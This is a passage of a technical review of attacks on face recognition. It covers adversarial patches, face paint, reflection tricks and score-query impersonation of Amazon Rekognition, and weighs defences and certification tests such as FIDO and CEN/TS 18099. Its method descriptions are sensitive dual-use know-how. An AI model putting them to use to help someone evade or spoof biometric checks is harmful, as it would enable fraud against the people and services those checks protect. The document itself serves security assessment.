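The digital attack works because thousands of tiny changes push the score in the same direction. When a camera captures a face, light, distance, head angle, lens blur and sensor noise alter the pixel values. The system then finds, crops and resizes the face, which mixes neighbouring values. If the pattern shifts by a few pixels, many of its changes no longer line up with the gradient, and their effects on the score partly cancel out.

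A difference in cropping alone can make an attack much less successful, as Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*. They ran three published dodging attacks on 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities. The attacker had full knowledge of the matcher, ArcFace, but did not always know which of seven public programs the system used to find the face. The threshold corresponded to an FMR of 5%. When the attacker used the same program as the system, the attacks succeeded 99% to 100% of the time. When the attacker used a different one, success ranged from 100% down to 22%, depending on how differently the two programs cropped the picture. The resizing method made little difference.

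Even with the right program, an attack could lose strength because the altered pixels slightly moved the box that the program drew around the face. For one attack, the average similarity between the altered picture and the original rose from −0.58 to −0.30. That score is still very low, but a weaker attack might have failed.

Attackers answer this problem by optimising over many conditions at once, a method called expectation over transformations. For dodging, the search becomes

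$$\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[s\big(F(T(x+\delta)),t_a\big)\Big],$$

where $T$ is a random disturbance, such as a change of light or pose, and $\mathbb{E}_T$ is the average over such disturbances. The result is usually weaker under any one condition than a change made for that condition, but it keeps working when conditions vary. Croft and colleagues saw this trade-off when they averaged over several cropping programs and resizing methods. Against the cropping program that had resisted one attack best, success rose from 66% to 90%. Against the program that the attacker had originally assumed, the similarity became less extreme (−0.17 instead of −0.58), though the attack still always succeeded.

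The average covers only disturbances the attacker thought of. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) also note in *Adversarial Camouflage* that patches made this way generally need to be precisely made and rigidly applied, which suits a flat object better than a face that bends and moves.

### Transfer to a matcher the attacker has not seen

An attacker who works on a substitute model can improve the odds of transfer by averaging over several substitutes $F_1,\dots,F_K$:

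$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}s\big(F_k(x+\delta),F_k(x_v)\big),$$

with $x_v$ a photograph of the victim. *Adv-TGD* uses three substitutes. The idea is reasonable because matchers have a lot in common. Of the ten open models that Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested, for instance, four had learned from the same photo collection. *FACESEC*, a 2021 evaluation of five face-recognition systems, found that accurate knowledge of the network's design helped a black-box attacker significantly more than knowledge of the training photographs. A vendor that publishes its architecture and keeps its training data secret has therefore protected the less useful of the two.

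How well an attack transfers to other models also depends on what it changes. Shapira and colleagues compared BoundStyle with DiffPrivate, an earlier attack that also makes visible edits to a face. They divided each attack's success rate on other models by its success rate on the model used to create the images, so 1 means perfect transfer. On Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), BoundStyle scored 0.76 and DiffPrivate 0.43. On VGG-Face, a second photo collection, BoundStyle scored 0.86 and DiffPrivate 0.68.

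This seems to be because DiffPrivate adds invisible pixel patterns to its visible edits. Compressing or blurring the pictures greatly weakened DiffPrivate but hardly affected BoundStyle. Pixel patterns tend to exploit the quirks of one network, whereas age, pose and lighting affect every matcher.

The largest edits reduced the share of genuine LFW pairs that the seven undefended matchers recognised from over 99% to about 46% on average. Human accuracy also dropped substantially, so part of the attack's success came from pictures that no longer looked much like the person. With the next-largest edits, the matchers still recognised about 74% of genuine pairs, which is the fairer figure for an attack that must not arouse suspicion. The attacker had full access to each model, and the threshold corresponded to an FMR of 1%.

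Making a patch look natural can also make it less effective against models it was not built on, at least for pedestrians. Claudel and colleagues tested dodging on re-identification, which means finding the same pedestrian in pictures from other cameras. They measured mean average precision, which is 100% when every correct picture comes at the top of the results. A conspicuous patch cut an unseen model's score from 72% to 0.4%. A natural-looking patch cut that score only to 43%, although it cut the score of the model used to build it from 90% to 5%. Shrinking the patch to a third of its size also weakened the attack, raising the score from 0.3% to 60%. These figures come from whole-body pictures and should not go into a register entry for a face matcher.

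### Spectacles, patches and face paint

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) made research on wearable evasion widely known. The attacker could change only the physical objects that the camera filmed, not the image file, as a later paper from the same group, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), explains. The main target was a 39-layer face network, according to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). Volunteers wore spectacle frames with computed colouring, and the network identified one wearer as the actress Milla Jovovich. Claudel and colleagues cite success rates of up to 97% for dodging and 75% for impersonation.

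Those figures are best cases against a 2016 network. In Claudel and colleagues' comparison of impersonation methods, the spectacles reach 9.1%, a hat-based attack 4.7% and their patch 26.7%. They concede that their method is not better than existing ones, so the ranking is doubtful, but the gap between 75% and 9.1% is a reason not to use the old figure in a current assessment. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, describes a later experiment with 50 people that projected light onto faces and found weaknesses in two open-source systems and one commercial one. The recent studies use fewer people.

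#### A patch tested on ten people

In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) designed a printed patch for dodging, using only the similarity scores that ArcFace returned over some 10,000 to 20,000 queries. They then tested the same patch on FaceNet and SphereFace, which they had not used to design it. The table gives the share of genuine LFW pairs that each matcher no longer recognised when the researchers pasted a patch into the image file.

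| What covered part of the face | ArcFace | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| The same area from a stranger's face | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| The optimised patch | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

The optimisation clearly accounts for the effect on ArcFace. On FaceNet, a piece of somebody else's face produces most of the effect, so the 86.4% is weak evidence that the patch transfers by exploiting a flaw the two models share.

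Ten participants then wore the patch and walked towards a camera for 60 seconds, once indoors and once outdoors in daylight. The researchers compared each video frame with a large photo collection to which they had added ten reference pictures of each participant. ArcFace identified the wrong person in 63% to 72% of frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. The researchers report no FMR and no error rates for the same people without the patch, an omission that matters especially for FaceNet. The error rate was no lower outdoors than indoors, but participants turned their heads by no more than 15 degrees and all the tests used one patch design.

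These figures are per-frame rates, but a dodger who walks past a watchlist camera has to escape in nearly every frame. On ArcFace, the right person was still the best match in 28% to 37% of frames. If ten frames were independent and the matcher missed the wearer in each with a probability of 65%, the wearer would escape in all ten only about 1% of the time. The true chance is higher, because neighbouring frames resemble each other and the best match must also pass the threshold before an alert sounds. Even so, a frame-level rate overstates the chance of walking past unrecognised. Kaznacheev and colleagues also acknowledge that human observers would probably notice the patch.

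#### Face paint on twenty people

Borsukiewicz and colleagues looked for a pattern that anyone could paint on their face to avoid recognition. They optimised candidate patterns using full access to four open models and tested them on ten. They first had an image generator apply the best patterns to 92 photographs of 32 people, then painted 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs in five poses and at two distances. The table shows how often some of the matchers still recognised the person.

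| Matcher | Optimised pattern, generated pictures | Optimised pattern, real faces | Random pattern, real faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (trained on VGGFace2) | 16.2% | 48.7% | 90.8% |
| SFace (trained on synthetic faces) | 4.1% | 68.0% | 90.2% |
| IResNet50 | 31.0% | 80.1% | 95.7% |
| IResNet100 | 11.7% | 95.0% | 98.4% |
| IResNet18 | 16.8% | 97.2% | 99.0% |
| EdgeFace (a transformer) | 44.2% | 94.4% | 98.4% |
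| Average of all ten | 26.2% | 80.2% | 94.9% |

Without paint, the average was 99.5%. The pattern therefore worked in about three cases out of four on generated pictures and one in five on real faces. Borsukiewicz and colleagues argue that the simulation generally ranks patterns and models correctly. Only three patterns reached the real test, and they kept their order, but the models did not: IResNet100 was the third easiest of the ten to fool in the simulation and the second hardest on real faces. A simulation like this can help a tester choose a pattern to try, but an assessor should not take a matcher's score from it.

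The real test was also easy for the matchers. The researchers photographed each person on a single day, in good and constant light, and set each model's threshold using that day's unpainted photographs. A watchlist camera compares a passer-by with an older picture and needs a strict threshold, so paint might work more often there. Several volunteers could not unlock their phones while painted, which fits this explanation, but this evidence is anecdotal and had no control, so any face paint may have had the same effect.

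### A reflection in front of the camera

An attack can also change the light before it reaches the lens. In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) use an old stage illusion to superimpose a reflected image of another person's face on the attacker's. The attacker needs a picture of the target but no access to the matcher or its scores.

The researchers tested five open matchers with pictures of 100 people and set the thresholds at FMRs of 5% and 1%. In the table, "accepted as somebody else" means the matcher assigned a frame to a person other than the one playing the attacker. "Accepted as the target" counts only frames assigned to the person in the reflection.

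| Matcher | Accepted as somebody else, FMR 5% | Accepted as the target, FMR 5% | Accepted as somebody else, FMR 1% | Accepted as the target, FMR 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 32.75% | 6.73% | 13.67% | 0.00% |
| VGG-Face | 26.70% | 6.07% | 2.84% | 2.84% |
| buffalo_l | 9.30% | 9.30% | 7.26% | 7.26% |
| AdaFace | 8.35% | 8.35% | 5.52% | 5.52% |
| MagFace | 0.55% | 0.47% | 0.04% | 0.00% |

Most of the headline figure of 32.75% consists of matches with a third person whose face was not in the picture. These are of little use to an attacker, and the loose threshold may explain many of them. A stranger compared with 100 enrolled people at an FMR of 5% would match at least one of them more than 99% of the time, by the watchlist formula. Attempts to impersonate a specific victim never succeeded in more than 9.3% of frames, and on ArcFace the rate dropped to zero at the stricter setting.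 An FMR of 1% is still ten times looser than the Frontex limit.

The results for buffalo_l, a newer matcher, deserve more attention than those for ArcFace. All its wrong matches were with the intended target, and 27 of the 100 recordings contained at least one accepted frame, at both thresholds. Recordings lasted 12 to 15 seconds, about as long as someone might stand at a door. They include stretches with a faint reflection or none, which lowers the share of accepted frames. MagFace resisted almost completely, but it rejected 14.8% of genuine pictures without a reflection, which would be too many for most entrances.

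Fitzsimmons and Czajka used a photograph on a laptop screen as the "attacker" instead of a living person, and re-photographed it with the reflection added. They argue that tests with people would not change their conclusions, but a real face has depth, moves and reflects the light in the room. They also report that the attack got past liveness checks, though those checks already accepted about 90% to 95% of plain pictures on the screen. An operator could reasonably record the Ghost Attack as plausible but not yet demonstrated with a living attacker.

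### Training a matcher on altered faces

The most direct defence is adversarial training. For a model with parameters $\theta$ and a training loss $L_\theta$, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L_\theta(x+\delta)\Big].$$

The inner step looks for the most harmful change, and the outer step adjusts the model to withstand it. Shapira and colleagues apply this to a matcher with a triplet loss,

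$$L=\max\big(0,\ s(n,a)-s(p,a)+\mu\big),$$

where $a$ is the template of an altered photograph, $p$ that of another photograph of the same person, and $n$ that of the most similar stranger in the current batch. The loss reaches 0 once the altered photograph scores higher with its owner than with the stranger by the margin $\mu$. The full method, StyleAT, also trains on clean photographs and on pictures with added pixel changes. Training one model took about four days on eight graphics processors, even with a weak, fast version of BoundStyle.

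The table shows how often one matcher, RepVGG, still recognised genuine pairs when the attacker had full access to the matcher and the defence. The threshold corresponds to an FMR of 1%. DOA is an older defence that trains on faces partly covered by adversarial patches and was designed with spectacles in mind.

| Photographs and attack | No defence | DOA | StyleAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW, no attack | 99.1% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
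| LFW, BoundStyle, second-largest edit | 69.4% | 72.7% | 84.7% |
| LFW, BoundStyle, largest edit | 40.5% | 34.5% | 54.3% |
| LFW, DiffPrivate, largest edit | 38.0% | 43.1% | 50.0% |
| VGG-Face, BoundStyle, second-largest edit | 60.3% | 57.0% | 69.9% |
| VGG-Face, BoundStyle, largest edit | 32.0% | 27.6% | 35.7% |
| VGG-Face, DiffPrivate, largest edit | 17.4% | 21.3% | 20.6% |

The sample has 216 pairs from LFW and 156 from VGG-Face, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about seven to eight points. The gains on LFW look real, but those in the last two rows could be chance. The improvement against DiffPrivate on LFW is encouraging because DiffPrivate was not used in training. DOA made the matcher worse in several cases against a type of attack that DOA was not designed for.

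StyleAT helps much less when the attacker adapts to it. When attackers prepared DiffPrivate pictures on the undefended RepVGG without knowing about the defence, the StyleAT version recognised 88.9% of LFW pairs at the largest edit, against 38.0% for the undefended model. When they attacked the defended model itself, it recognised 50.0%, which reduced its advantage from 51 points to 12. A vendor who reports only results against attacks built on another model is therefore giving the favourable case.

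A developer can sometimes prove a bound on how much small changes to a picture affect the score, but the bound doesn't cover larger changes. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) describes an attack that generates a new face instead of making small changes to an existing picture, and tests it on matchers with adversarial training and on one with a proven bound. One of the models was vulnerable, while others with adversarial training withstood the attack. Robustness against small pixel changes can evidently carry over to a different attack, but an assessor can't assume it will.

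StyleAT may also reduce privacy, because models that resist evasion seem to leak their training faces more easily. Shapira and colleagues did not test for this.

### Checking the input, or asking a second matcher

Operators who can't retrain a bought matcher can process pictures before they reach it. Filters compress, blur or slightly distort every picture to destroy small patterns, while purification redraws the picture with a generator. Shapira and colleagues tried both defenses against attackers who did not know about them. Filters raised recognition by up to 31.5 points against DiffPrivate but by no more than 6.0 against BoundStyle, whose visible edits survive blurring. DiffPure, a purification method, raised recognition by up to 36.6 points against DiffPrivate but lowered it by up to 6.0 against BoundStyle.

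The filter tests did not include attackers who know which filter is in place. Such an attacker can include the filter among the random disturbances $T$ and optimise over it. The result might resemble the experiment with cropping programs, where an unexpected change to the picture cut the attack's success sharply and averaging over such changes recovered much of the loss. Filters are cheap and may well stop careless attackers, but these results don't support a low residual score against skilled ones.

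Shapira and colleagues point out that even a perfect detector of altered pictures would not tell the system who the person is. It would also flag pictures with harmless beauty filters, and existing detectors often fail on pictures from generators they were not trained on. At a remote identity check, the operator can ask a flagged customer for another picture. With a street camera, the flag can only prompt somebody to look at the picture.

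None of these studies tests running several different matchers together as a defence, but the transfer figures allow a rough estimate of how well it would work against dodging. On LFW, BoundStyle kept 76% of its success on average when it moved to another model, so a second matcher should catch at least about a quarter of the pictures that fooled the first. DiffPrivate kept 43%, so a second matcher should catch more than half. Both estimates assume that the attacker prepares for only one of the two matchers. An attacker who expects both can use the averaged search over several substitutes, and it is unknown how much a second matcher would then help.

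The operator also has to decide how to combine the two matchers' results. To resist dodging, the system must raise an alert when either matcher finds a match, which can almost double the false alerts if both have the same FMR. To resist impersonation, it must admit a person only when both matchers accept them, so it locks out anyone whom either matcher wrongly rejects.

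## Tests of commercial products and certification

Most matchers in the laboratory studies were open models that the researchers could download and inspect. Buyers get a closed product with its own face detector, threshold and sometimes camera. They can use two kinds of evidence about it. Researchers attack the product from outside and publish how often the attacks succeed. Testing laboratories, usually working for the vendor, check the product against a published standard and support a certificate if it passes.

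### Impersonation at a high-security threshold

*Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) tested how well raising the match threshold prevents impersonation on Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that returns a confidence value from 0 to 100 instead of a similarity. The default threshold is 80, and Amazon recommends 99 for law enforcement. The attacker in the study knows nothing about Rekognition's internals or the victim's appearance, but can submit 100 pictures and see the confidence value for each match against the victim's enrolled face. The attacker uses these values to estimate the victim's template in an open model, then rebuilds a face from the estimate.

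Earlier attacks of this kind failed at strict thresholds because the estimate was too rough. Kim and colleagues identified three sources of error: the open model and the attacked one measure similarity slightly differently, 100 scores determine only part of a template, and the network that generates the face image adds errors. On an open matcher, the rebuilt faces had an average similarity of 0.33 to the victim's. Removing the error from the mismatch between models raised this to 0.46, removing the image generation error as well raised it to 0.53, and choosing the best possible 100 directions raised it to 0.64. The threshold for a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million was about 0.52. Kim and colleagues then found ways to reduce all three errors without extra queries. The table shows how often Rekognition accepted the rebuilt faces.

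| Rekognition threshold | Earlier 100-query attack, LFW | New attack, LFW | New attack, CFP-FP | New attack, AgeDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (default) | 21.13% | 99.90% | 99.87% | 100.00% |
| 90 | 9.27% | 99.83% | 99.84% | 100.00% |
| 99 (recommended for law enforcement) | 0.33% | 92.80% | 95.24% | 96.87% |

CFP-FP is a collection of frontal and profile pictures. Against three open matchers, with the threshold set for an FMR of one in a million, the attack succeeded in 32.63% to 89.27% of cases. It succeeded least often against the matcher whose design, training photographs and training method all differed from those of the attacker's model. The Rekognition results aren't directly comparable with those for the open matchers because a confidence of 99 has no published FMR.

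The attack needs scores against the victim's enrolled record, which a login page that returns only yes or no does not supply. An attacker who buys separate access to Rekognition would need a photograph of the victim to obtain such scores, and could then submit that photograph instead of running the attack. The realistic attackers are therefore people who can read the service's raw responses, such as the insiders whom Kim and colleagues mention, and users of an application that displays its confidence values. The result is serious for systems that expose scores in these ways, because 100 queries are few enough to escape many rate limits and the attacker can choose all of them in advance.

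Kim and colleagues sent their pictures directly to the service, with no camera and no check for a live person. They argue that the weakness is in the extractor and that an attacker could combine their attack with an existing spoofing method, but they did not test the combination. Rekognition sometimes gave the rebuilt faces higher confidence than a genuine second photograph, but the faces look unlike the victims, so a member of staff who compares the pictures might well notice.

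They also tested two possible defences on open matchers at an FMR of one in a million. A matcher trained to spread templates more evenly accepted 41.33% of the faces, while one designed to have a different template space from other models accepted 0.13%. The attacker used the same substitute model throughout, so the second result doesn't show how well the defence would work against someone who trained a closer substitute.

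### Dodging a commercial camera

Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, tested dodging on a commercial face recognition camera whose make they do not name. Their method, DiPA, computes a pattern using three open models and displays it on a smartphone held near the person's mouth. Each of five volunteers had five patterns per method and tried each pattern five times, for 125 trials per method.

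The camera failed to identify the right person in 56% of trials with one version of DiPA and in 48% with the other. Three earlier methods, which were not designed for phone screens, caused failures in 24% to 28% of trials. With five volunteers, the difference between the two versions means little. The gap to the earlier methods is more convincing, but some of the failures may come from covering part of the face. Leonenkova and colleagues write that a blank screen or a random pattern in the same place does not stop the camera from detecting the person correctly, but they give no rate for this control.

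The patterns were also tested on the commercial service Face++. The average similarity between the clean and altered pictures was 0.755 and 0.777 for the two versions of DiPA, and 0.784 to 0.804 for the earlier methods. The test set no threshold, so these figures do not show whether Face++ would have rejected any of the pairs. The camera result is more useful, although it is weak evidence about watchlists, where a person would have to hold up a phone for as long as the camera could see them.

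### What presentation attack tests measure

Certification laboratories normally start from copies of the victim's own face, finger, iris or voice. Their work centres on presentation attack detection, the part of a system that tries to tell a living person from a mask, print or recording. ISO/IEC (2023) sets out in the standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 how to test and report it. Two measures from that standard describe the detector alone. The attack presentation classification error rate is the share of fakes that it takes for real people, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate is the share of real people that it takes for fakes. A third, the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), describes the complete system:

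$$\mathrm{IAPAR}=\frac{\text{fakes of one type that the system accepts as the victim}}{\text{fakes of that type presented}}.$$

A fake counts towards IAPAR only if it gets past both the detector and the matcher. ISO/IEC 19989-3 places this kind of testing within the Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for passwordless login, certifies biometric components and remote face checks under its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (version 4.1, 2025), the most detailed public test plan. A laboratory recruits 15 people and makes 14 types of fake for each of them, six simple and eight that take more skill. It presents every fake ten times, for 150 attempts per type and 2,100 in all. The rules also limit the false accept rate (FAR) and the false reject rate (FRR).

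| Certificate | People in the error tests | FAR limit | FRR limit | IAPAR limit for each type of fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component, BioLevel 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| Component, BioLevel 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 15% |
| Component, BioLevel 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| Component, BioLevel 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 7% |
| Face verification, Level 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7%, and 4% over all types |
| Face verification, Level 2 | 100 | 0.033% | 7%, or 5% if the reference comes from a document's chip | 7%, and 4% over all types |

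For components, a higher level number means a stricter limit on fakes, and only a plus sign means a stricter limit on false accepts. (One passage in the rules gives BioLevel 2 a FAR limit of 0.01%, which a test on 25 people could not support.) Vendors at the levels tested on 25 people must also submit their own test data to support a FAR of one in 10,000 or better. According to Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime*, the laboratory tested a fingerprint component from the Taiwanese company Elan and measured a FAR of 0% (limit 1%), an FRR of 3.6% (limit 7%), and an IAPAR below 1% in 2,100 transactions (limit 7%).

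The IAPAR limits are more generous than they look, because they apply to a single transaction. FIDO allows a remote face check up to five transactions per user. If a type of fake succeeds 7% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.07)^5\approx 30\%.$$

At 15% it would be about 56%. These figures assume the attacker already has a fake as good as the laboratory's. Most certified products also score well below the limit, partly because vendors aim lower to avoid failing by bad luck. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* list shows an IAPAR of 0.00% for iProov's face verification and 1.76% for Candour's. Candour's rate would be 37 of 2,100 attempts.

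In 2026 FIDO revised its face verification rules. Version 5.0 requires more people in Level 2 tests and lowers the FAR and FRR limits, to bring the programme closer to NIST's digital identity guidelines, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026). The iProov and Candour certificates are based on version 4.0 and run until January 2028, so buyers will see certificates under both versions for some time.

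### What zero successes prove

Vendors like to announce that a laboratory's attacks all failed. Suppose the laboratory made 300 attempts and none succeeded. If each attempt has a true chance $p$ of success, the probability of 300 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{300}$. A true rate of 5% would produce such a run about twice in ten million tests, so the data practically rule it out. The usual convention is to keep every $p$ that would produce the result at least 5% of the time. The highest such $p$ solves

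$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.99\%.$$

If a test records no successes in 300 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. For a larger number of attempts $n$, the upper limit is close to $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

FIDO's tests of the FAR use the same reasoning at a lower confidence level, 80%. The smallest test has 25 people, who form $25\times24/2=300$ pairs. If none of the pairs produces a false accept, FIDO takes $1.61/300\approx0.54\%$ as the upper limit. A product whose true rate lies exactly at the limit would pass about one test in five, which FIDO accepts because it expects vendors to build in a margin. A stricter limit requires more pairs and therefore more people. For a limit of one in 10,000, FIDO uses 245 people, who form 29,890 pairs.

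The formula treats attempts as independent, but ten attempts with one mask provide less evidence than one attempt with each of ten masks, because the single mask may have a flaw that the detector always catches. The upper limit on the error rate for a product that let through no fakes in 2,100 attempts therefore depends on what counts as a separate trial.

| What counts as a separate trial | Number | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
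|---|---|---|
| Each presentation | 2,100 | 0.14% |
| Each fake | 210 | 1.4% |
| Each person copied | 15 | 18% |

The last row describes the extreme case in which some people's faces are easy to copy by any method and the rest are not. The true figure is probably between those in the first two rows. For a single type of fake, the same calculation gives 2% with 150 separate presentations and 18% with 15 separate fakes.

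FIDO applies its IAPAR limit to the measured rate without a margin for chance. A product that lets through 10 of 150 fakes of one type passes with a measured rate of about 7%, but its true rate could be about 11% even if all the presentations were independent. None of these limits applies to a type of fake that the laboratory did not make.

### Tests for injected video

ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks at the capture device, so it excludes injection attacks. In the guest post *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?*, Haider, an employee of an identity-checking vendor, warns small banks that passing a test for one kind of attack does not establish protection against the other.

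CEN, the European standards body, closed part of this gap with the technical specification CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024). According to its cover page, CEN's members approved the text in October 2024 for provisional application, with an initial validity of three years. The Serbian edition, ISS's *SRPS CEN/TS 18099:2025* (2025), gives the scope. Under the specification, laboratories try injection attacks and also check that the system still accepts legitimate users. They do not test presentation attacks, attacks at other points of the system, or the cryptography in the system's secure hardware.

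Under CEN/TS 18099, a laboratory certifies a product at a level such as "substantial" or "high" instead of reporting a rate such as IAPAR. It weights each attack by the time, expertise and access it requires, and the product must withstand the attacks up to the weight set for its level. The buyer learns how hard the attacks were, but not how often a weaker product would have failed. In February 2026 iProov's liveness product became the first to meet the "high" level, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *iProov tech earns top rating for injection attack defence* (2026). Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, reports that another vendor's product blocked every attempt.

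Some vendors hire security testers instead. In 2026 the firm Citadelo spent 16 days attacking an identity-checking toolkit from Innovatrics, without access to its source code or documentation, and did not get past the liveness check. This account, in Biometric Update's *Innovatrics strengthens biometric defenses with PAD, injection attack validation*, comes from the two companies. Skilled testers may find more in 16 days than hundreds of routine attempts would, but the result depends on their skill and cannot be turned into an error rate.

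FIDO's face verification certificate covers injection attacks only through a documentation review. Under version 4.1, the vendor documents its protections against injected and replayed data, and the laboratory checks that the documentation meets the requirement. FIDO says later versions may include penetration testing. The FIDO Alliance promotes the programme as a test of resistance to deepfakes, measured by the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR). IAPAR covers deepfake videos played on a screen in front of the camera, but not those that software feeds into the app.

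The US Department of Homeland Security runs tests of remote identity checks called RIVR. Kimery (2026), in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, reports that the department is extending them to explicitly target AI-generated identity documents and deepfakes. A government test can cover threats that vendors would not choose to have tested. A first draft of ISO/IEC 25456, an international standard on injection attacks, circulated in April 2025, and laboratories expect it to be published in 2027.

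### The laboratories' case

A certified test has several advantages over most academic experiments. The laboratory presents real objects to the real sensor, so the result covers the whole chain from camera to decision. The test uses 15 people and 210 fakes, whereas DiPA was tested by five volunteers. FIDO requires the IAPAR and FAR tests to use corresponding thresholds, and it measures the FRR at the same setting as the FAR. A vendor therefore cannot pass the spoofing test with a threshold that would lock out too many real customers.

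In *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a Biometric Update post sponsored by the laboratory iBeta, iBeta's David Yambay argues that testing the complete system is fairer than testing one component. He sees no reason to mark a product down because its dedicated detector missed an injected video if another part of the system stopped it. This argument is sound as long as the buyer installs the same combination of parts that the laboratory tested. Yambay also expects the weights to keep the method up to date, since an attack can be given a lower weight once tools make it easier.

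A certificate is good evidence that a system will usually reject someone using a printed photograph, a replayed video or a simple mask. In Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance* (2026), Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometrics calls presentation attack detection "fairly mature" and effective. He earns his living from such tests, but the low IAPARs on public certificates support his assessment.

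### What a certificate leaves untested

An IAPAR test does not include optimised inputs such as spectacles with a computed pattern. FIDO limits its presentation tests to attacks that require minimal expertise and uses only fakes that copy the victim. It warns that the FAR does not show how well a system resists a dedicated attack. ISO/IEC 19989-2, a companion standard on recognition performance, allows evaluators to consider attacks on captured data that exploit weaknesses in the matching algorithm, but its prescribed performance tests use impostors who follow the normal instructions for use. IAPAR also excludes dodging, because it counts only fakes that the system accepts as somebody else. A FIDO certificate is therefore no evidence of how well a watchlist camera resists dodging.

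These tests also do not cover template theft. ISO/IEC 30107-3 explicitly excludes system-level security assessment, and CEN/TS 18099 covers only the path between sensor and extractor. A product can therefore pass these tests with perfect results and still store templates from which a thief can reconstruct faces.

The tests provide little evidence of how well a product resists an attacker who adapts. FIDO goes some way towards testing this by requiring laboratories to tailor four of the eight harder types of fake to the product's technology. But the laboratory must also give the vendor the recipes, procedures and materials well before the test. This makes results repeatable and lets vendors fix weaknesses, but the test then measures defence against attacks the vendor knows about in advance. Real attackers can see which attempts fail and change their method without warning the vendor.

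Buyers also mostly see passing results. FIDO lets the laboratory give its report only to the vendor and FIDO, and only the vendor may share it further. A product that failed three times before it passed has the same certificate as one that passed on its first attempt. Buyers can ask the vendor for the full report, which gives the IAPAR for each type of fake.

Finally, a certificate applies to one version and one setting. Candour's entry lists version numbers for five separate modules. An update to any product can change how well an attack works. In its developers' tests, the earlier attack on Rekognition had a success rate of 29.6% on AgeDB at the default threshold, but Kim and colleagues measured 15.53% when they repeated it, and suspect that Amazon had replaced its model in between. The success rate fell in this case, but another update could raise it. If a bank lowers the threshold because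 customers complain about rejections, the laboratory's FAR and IAPAR no longer apply to its system, even though the certificate remains valid.

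## Reported attacks and breaches in deployed systems

Criminals have got past face checks outside the laboratory, and a few of these cases are well documented. In most of them, the two faces the system compared looked alike, and another part of the process failed. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, collects such cases in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and labels each one an incident or an exercise. Seven of the first 41 case studies concern face recognition at least in part.

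| Case | MITRE's label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai tax office, from 2018 | Incident | Two people passed the identity check and issued fake invoices |
| Clearview AI, 2020 | Incident | An outside researcher reached the company's code and the keys to 70,000 video samples |
| Commercial face identification service, 2020 | Exercise | MITRE's own testers made the service misidentify a face |
| Android apps, 2021 | Exercise | Microsoft researchers found 54 apps, some with face login, whose models an attacker could tamper with |
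| ID.me and Californian unemployment benefits, 2020–2021 | Incident | One man collected at least $3.4 million |
| Mobile face check, 2024 | Exercise | Testers from the vendor iProov got past the check with an injected face swap |
| ProKYC, 2024 | Incident | Security researchers found a deepfake tool on sale to criminals |

Only the Shanghai and California entries record a completed fraud. The ProKYC entry describes a product and how a buyer could use it.

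### Frauds that got past a face check

The California case is the best documented, because it ended in a prison sentence. ID.me verified applicants by comparing a selfie with the photograph on a driving licence. One man obtained fake licences that combined other people's details with pictures of himself in wigs, then wore the matching wig for each selfie. Between October 2020 and December 2021 he filed at least 180 false claims, and the state approved dozens of them. In May 2023 a court sentenced him to six years and nine months for this and another fraud. MITRE classifies both this case and its own testers' attack on a face identification service as evasion of an AI model. But the weak point in the California case was the forged licence, and even a perfect matcher would have accepted him because his face was in both pictures.

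In Shanghai, two people deceived the tax authority's online identity check so that their shell company could issue fake invoices. They bought high-definition photographs on a black market and turned them into a video that replaced the camera feed, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, which relays a Chinese newspaper's account of the prosecution. This was an injection attack with a real person's face, so here too the matcher probably judged the likeness correctly.

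The invoices had a face value of 500 million yuan (US$76.2 million), but the newspaper gives the fraudsters' earnings only as "millions of yuan". ATLAS describes the same case as a fraud in which two individuals collected $77 million, and a MITRE (2023) fact sheet reports "losses of over $77 million through an adversarial attack". An assessor who copied the fact sheet into a risk register would overstate the loss and would probably mistake the attack for one that used an optimised input, as in laboratory studies.

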